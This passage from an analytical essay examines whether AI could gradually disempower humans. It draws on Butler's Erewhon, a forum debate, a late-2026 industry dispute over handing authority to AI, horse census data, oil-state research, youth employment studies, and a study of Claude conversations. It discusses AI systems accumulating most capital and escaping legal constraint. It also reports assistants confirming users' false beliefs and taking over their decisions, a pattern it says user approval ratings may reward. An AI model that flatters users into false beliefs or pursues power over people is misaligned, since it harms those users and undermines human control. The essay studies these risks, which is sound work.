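The professor never answers the contented party's argument that it would be folly to reject advantages "merely because they involve a greater gain to others than to ourselves". Matthew Barnett made a similar case in January 2025, in a forum reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He argued that people could likewise trade peacefully with AI systems that had different goals, and both could benefit.

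Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to sell if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could live on property such as land, businesses and investments, as retirees do, and that the law would protect them. He pointed out that any individual is already extremely weak compared with the rest of society, yet few people live in fear that everyone else will rob or kill them.

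Turner doubted that law would bind systems much more capable than people, since chimpanzees could never have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests. He also thought that AI systems would earn better returns on capital and eventually own nearly all of it. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal wealth, and people earn 3% a year while the AI systems earn 6%. After fifty years, people are more than four times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 50% to about 19%. This supports Barnett if prices stay constant. But if the price of land also rises 6% a year, people's wealth buys less than a quarter of the land it bought at the start.

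Barnett's comparison with the individual in society is weaker than it looks. The individual's neighbours are about as vulnerable as he is and want the same laws for their own protection. AI systems that had little to fear from one another, or could protect themselves by other means, might not want those laws.

Barnett's moral argument goes further than anything the contented party says. He argues that AI systems may have interests that matter and that the line between biological and silicon minds is arbitrary. Parents let their children grow up and pursue their own goals, and he suggests that people might owe AI the same freedom.

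When Wiblin raised this kind of argument, Duvenaud answered that people should stay in control and then decide what kind of future to create, which could include a flourishing machine civilisation. This keeps the decision reversible, but if AI systems have morally important interests, it resembles telling the peasants to wait until the aristocrats approve. Barnett's position is a serious one if AI systems do have such interests and the law continues to protect people who have little power. He gives reasons to hope that the law will do so, but Turner's objections to this still stand.

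### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly over consent on 25 November 2026. Mills reported in Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, thought people would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They reasoned that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it becomes hard to justify driving, and that the same could apply to curing diseases or preventing disasters.

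Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

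Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that Mills had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task. He opposes the first but often favours the second, giving driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as examples. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he would still slow or stop some uses to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI on its own. Axios stood by its original story.

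The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The remark about safety-critical cases does fit Amodei's distinction, since it concerns tasks. A passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" fits less well, because it concerns deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing. He suggested there that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values.

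Amodei's distinction answers the charge that he wants machines to rule, but it doesn't answer the modern thesis, in which nobody has to hand over government itself. A parliament could hand budgeting over to machines one useful task at a time. Its members could still reject the budget, but after some years they might have nobody who could write another.

Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mowshowitz criticizes the whole industry more harshly. He thinks the companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan, and that every alternative is worse except not building superintelligence. Lovely (2026) complains in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for a project to replace people with machines, or would if given the chance.

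Many people in the industry seem resigned to a handover to AI rather than pleased by it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take over the direction of society a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He urged his listeners to reject the consensus and published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying.

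Butler predicted that people would acquiesce because machines would feed and clothe them more cheaply. The lab employee is giving up because he believes that nobody can stop the process. The effect could be the same, because people who believe this seldom try to stop it.

### Whether Butler influenced the modern argument

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Butler, and the similarity between the arguments does not prove that Butler influenced theirs. Alan Turing is a possible link. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk from about 1951, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should then expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

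Turing therefore took Butler's conclusion but not his mechanism. In Turing's account, machines take control because they are cleverer, don't die and can improve their thinking by talking to one another. He doesn't mention competition between the machines' owners. He also thought intellectuals were probably wrong to fear for their jobs, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. The modern thesis depends on the expectation that machines will replace people in such jobs.

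Butler also influenced fiction. E. M. Forster acknowledged a debt to him, and Taylor and Dorin find echoes of *Erewhon* in Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people who depend on a global machine for everything become physically feeble. Taylor and Dorin regard present debates about AI as the continuation of a conversation that began in the 1860s. The subject does go back that far, but this doesn't show that the modern authors got their argument from Butler, even indirectly. They could have reached it independently by asking what competition does to people who can be replaced, which is much the same question that Butler used Darwin's theory to answer.

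## What history, employment data and records of AI use show

### Working horses

Butler compared people's life under the machines to that of domestic animals such as horses, comfortable for as long as they stay profitable. American farm horses stopped being profitable after about 1920, and competition replaced them almost completely as workers, a decline that census takers recorded. The figures in USDA's *Horses and Mules* cover only farms and include donkeys.

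| Census year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.1 million | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −61% |

Cities gave up their horses earlier than farms did. According to Time, the number of horses in the United States, excluding mules, fell from 23.0 million in 1910 to 21.5 million in 1920. Horses kept off farms accounted for nearly all of that decline, falling from 3.2 million to 1.7 million.

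Tractors replaced horses and mules on farms. Farmers had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to agricultural census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026). A 1943 study in the South, cited in Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that a tractor could cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs that mules had done. In 1956 about a third of farms still used a horse or mule for work on at least one day, but two-thirds of those farms did so on fewer than ten days that year.

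Farmers could shrink the horse herd without slaughter by breeding too few foals to replace the animals that died. This probably explains most of the decline in 1940, when the number of horses slaughtered for animal food in federally inspected plants equalled only 6% of the fall in the herd. By 1956 the figure had reached 49%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. Officials could misread such a slow decline. Time reported that in the mid-1920s the Department of Agriculture was advising farmers to breed more mares.

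According to census figures, farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840, 8.3 million in 1870 and three times that many by 1920. Horse numbers grew throughout the age of steam, partly because railways still needed horse-drawn wagons to meet their trains. An observer in 1915 could have pointed to a lifetime of evidence that machines made horses more useful. Locomotives had done so, but that did not show what would happen once a machine could pull a plough more cheaply than a horse.

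What happened to horses is still an imperfect guide to what may happen to people. Horses own nothing, so they gained nothing from the tractor, whereas people can own shares in tractor companies. Horses also can't vote to tax tractors, learn another trade or refuse to work, and their owners decide how many foals to breed.

Horse numbers also recovered somewhat. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* cites a census count of 3.7 million horses and other equines on farms in 2002, up 19% in five years, and an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses of all kinds in 2003. The methods differ too much to add these figures to the table. Americans now keep most of their horses for riding and sport, so the animals are closer to Musk's pet Labradors than to Butler's working stock. People have kept horses in existence because they are fond of them, but in much smaller numbers than when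 they kept them for work.

### States that live on oil

Human societies offer a better test of implicit alignment. A government that sells oil needs less tax from its citizens, so if rulers listen to citizens because they need them, such governments should be less democratic than others.

In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those most reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. He proposed three reasons. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less say in government. It also pays for police and soldiers. Finally, it brings growth without moving many people into the industrial and office jobs in which they tend to become better educated and better organised.

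In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that anyone who compares Saudi Arabia with Denmark risks attributing to oil the effects of other differences between the two countries. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. In general, the countries did not, and some of the tests found a slight tendency toward more democracy.

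Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross went back to the same data in 2014. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth hindered moves to democracy only after this change, an effect that is largely hidden when averaged over a series running back to 1800. Choosing where to split the data makes it easier to find an effect, but this split is reasonable because oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money.

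Ross's review, "What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?" (2015), concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than saying that oil destroys democracies. Norway was an established democracy when it began producing oil and has remained one. This gives some support to the case for setting the rules on AI revenue before governments come to depend on it.

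Oil replaces only one of the things that governments need from people. Oil states still need soldiers who obey and officials who come to work, whereas under the modern thesis AI would take over those jobs too. Research on oil states could therefore understate the danger from AI.

In the Gulf monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work but have far fewer rights than citizens, whose labour the state could more easily do without. This complicates the argument that states treat people well because they need their labour. Citizenship, family ties and the ruler's need for a loyal following evidently matter a great deal too. The citizens live well but have little political say, which looks much like relative disempowerment.

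### Are people ceasing to be needed at work?

Workers have so far fared much better than horses. Pay and benefits averaged about 64% of US nonfarm business output from 1947 to 2000, according to Fleck, Glaser and Sprague (2011), economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mainframes, industrial robots and personal computers all came into use during those years. The share then fell to just under 58% in late 2010. That was years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused the fall.

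The long stability is evidence that people find new work when machines take over the old. It is weaker as a forecast, just as horse numbers in 1915 were a poor guide to the decline that followed. A national share can also hold steady while one group of workers does badly.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for such groups in payroll records from ADP. They followed the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a time, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. They found no sign of widespread job losses. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

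Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and base pay hardly moved. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. Young people also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge picked up through practice. This fits the modern concern about training, because junior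 staff ordinarily acquire that practical knowledge on the way to becoming senior.

It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study and called that diagnosis flawed. In the revised version, the researchers address one rival explanation, higher interest rates, by showing that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

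French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office occupations.

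Yet firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms, and fewer contracts were ending. Newcomers may therefore have found fewer vacancies because employees were staying in their jobs, regardless of what AI can do.

Canadian researchers are more doubtful. Statistics Canada found little evidence in November 2026 that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak labour market. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that up to December 2025, employment generally grew whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, has found that unemployed people have more trouble getting work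 in highly exposed occupations, although workers in them are no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs.

These studies all measure what employers have done so far, whereas the Remote Labor Index measures what AI could do if employers let it. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, using real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. The score is the share of projects in which an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

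Such a steep rise in 13 months makes the stable employment totals less reassuring, because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool. But the index doesn't translate directly into jobs. A client who receives good work four times in ten still needs someone to identify the six that aren't good, and freelance projects come with a written brief, which much office work lacks.

Google's account of its own programming shows how people can remain necessary while doing much less of the work. According to Decrypt's October 2026 report "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", AI was writing most of Google's production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure includes changes with any human involvement, so it doesn't measure how much time people spent on them or how many engineers Google would need. Many American farms would likewise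 have counted as using horses in 1956, however little work the horses did.

### What people hand over to AI assistants

Butler's contented party expect people to acquiesce because each step brings comfort or profit. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about individuals. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest, so no researcher had to read private exchanges.

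The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential is severe, for example, when an assistant confirms a delusion about government surveillance (distorted belief) or when a user lets the assistant make decisions in many areas of life (distorted action).

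The definition distinguishes dependence on machines from subjection to them, so losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars may be just as able to go where they want.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the assistant.

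Users mostly asked for this treatment, requesting a verdict on whether a partner was manipulative or the exact message to send, and they seldom pushed back. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such ratings to train assistants, so a company that trained only for customers' approval could make the problem worse. Conversations with this potential also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

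Approval in the moment is weak evidence of consent. Some users who sent messages drafted by the assistant regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Many who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, but they may not have understood what had happened to them. The sample also comes from one week of one company's product, and the company rated it with its own models. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

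Sharma and colleagues link these private exchanges to institutions by arguing that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's staff let an assistant decide which stories matter, and the paper outsells a rival whose editors decide for themselves. The values behind the news then change, although people still work at both papers. This is a plausible addition to the modern thesis, but the study doesn't test it. Asking an assistant how to answer a text message is very different from letting it run a ministry, and Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured.

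### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

In both the horse counts and the employment studies, a decline first appears among the young. Farmers bred fewer foals while older horses went on working, and American and French employers have hired fewer young people while keeping their experienced staff. Anyone who waits for mass layoffs may therefore notice a decline late. But total employment has so far kept growing, whereas the number of farm horses fell by a quarter within ten years of its peak.

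Horses and the citizens of Gulf oil states fared differently when the economy didn't need their work. The number of horses collapsed as demand for their work fell. Gulf citizens live comfortably even though their states could hire others to do most of their jobs, but research on oil suggests that they give up political influence. People with a legal claim on the state's income are clearly safer than horses, but no oil state has yet had a ruler who could enforce his orders without human soldiers, so it is unknown how long such a claim would last under one.

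The evidence also differs in whether the people affected consented. People who let Claude settle their quarrels asked it to and often approved of the result, much as Butler's contented party predicted, whereas graduates who can't find a first job didn't agree to their situation. The same person may well be in both groups, since users also ask Claude to write job applications.
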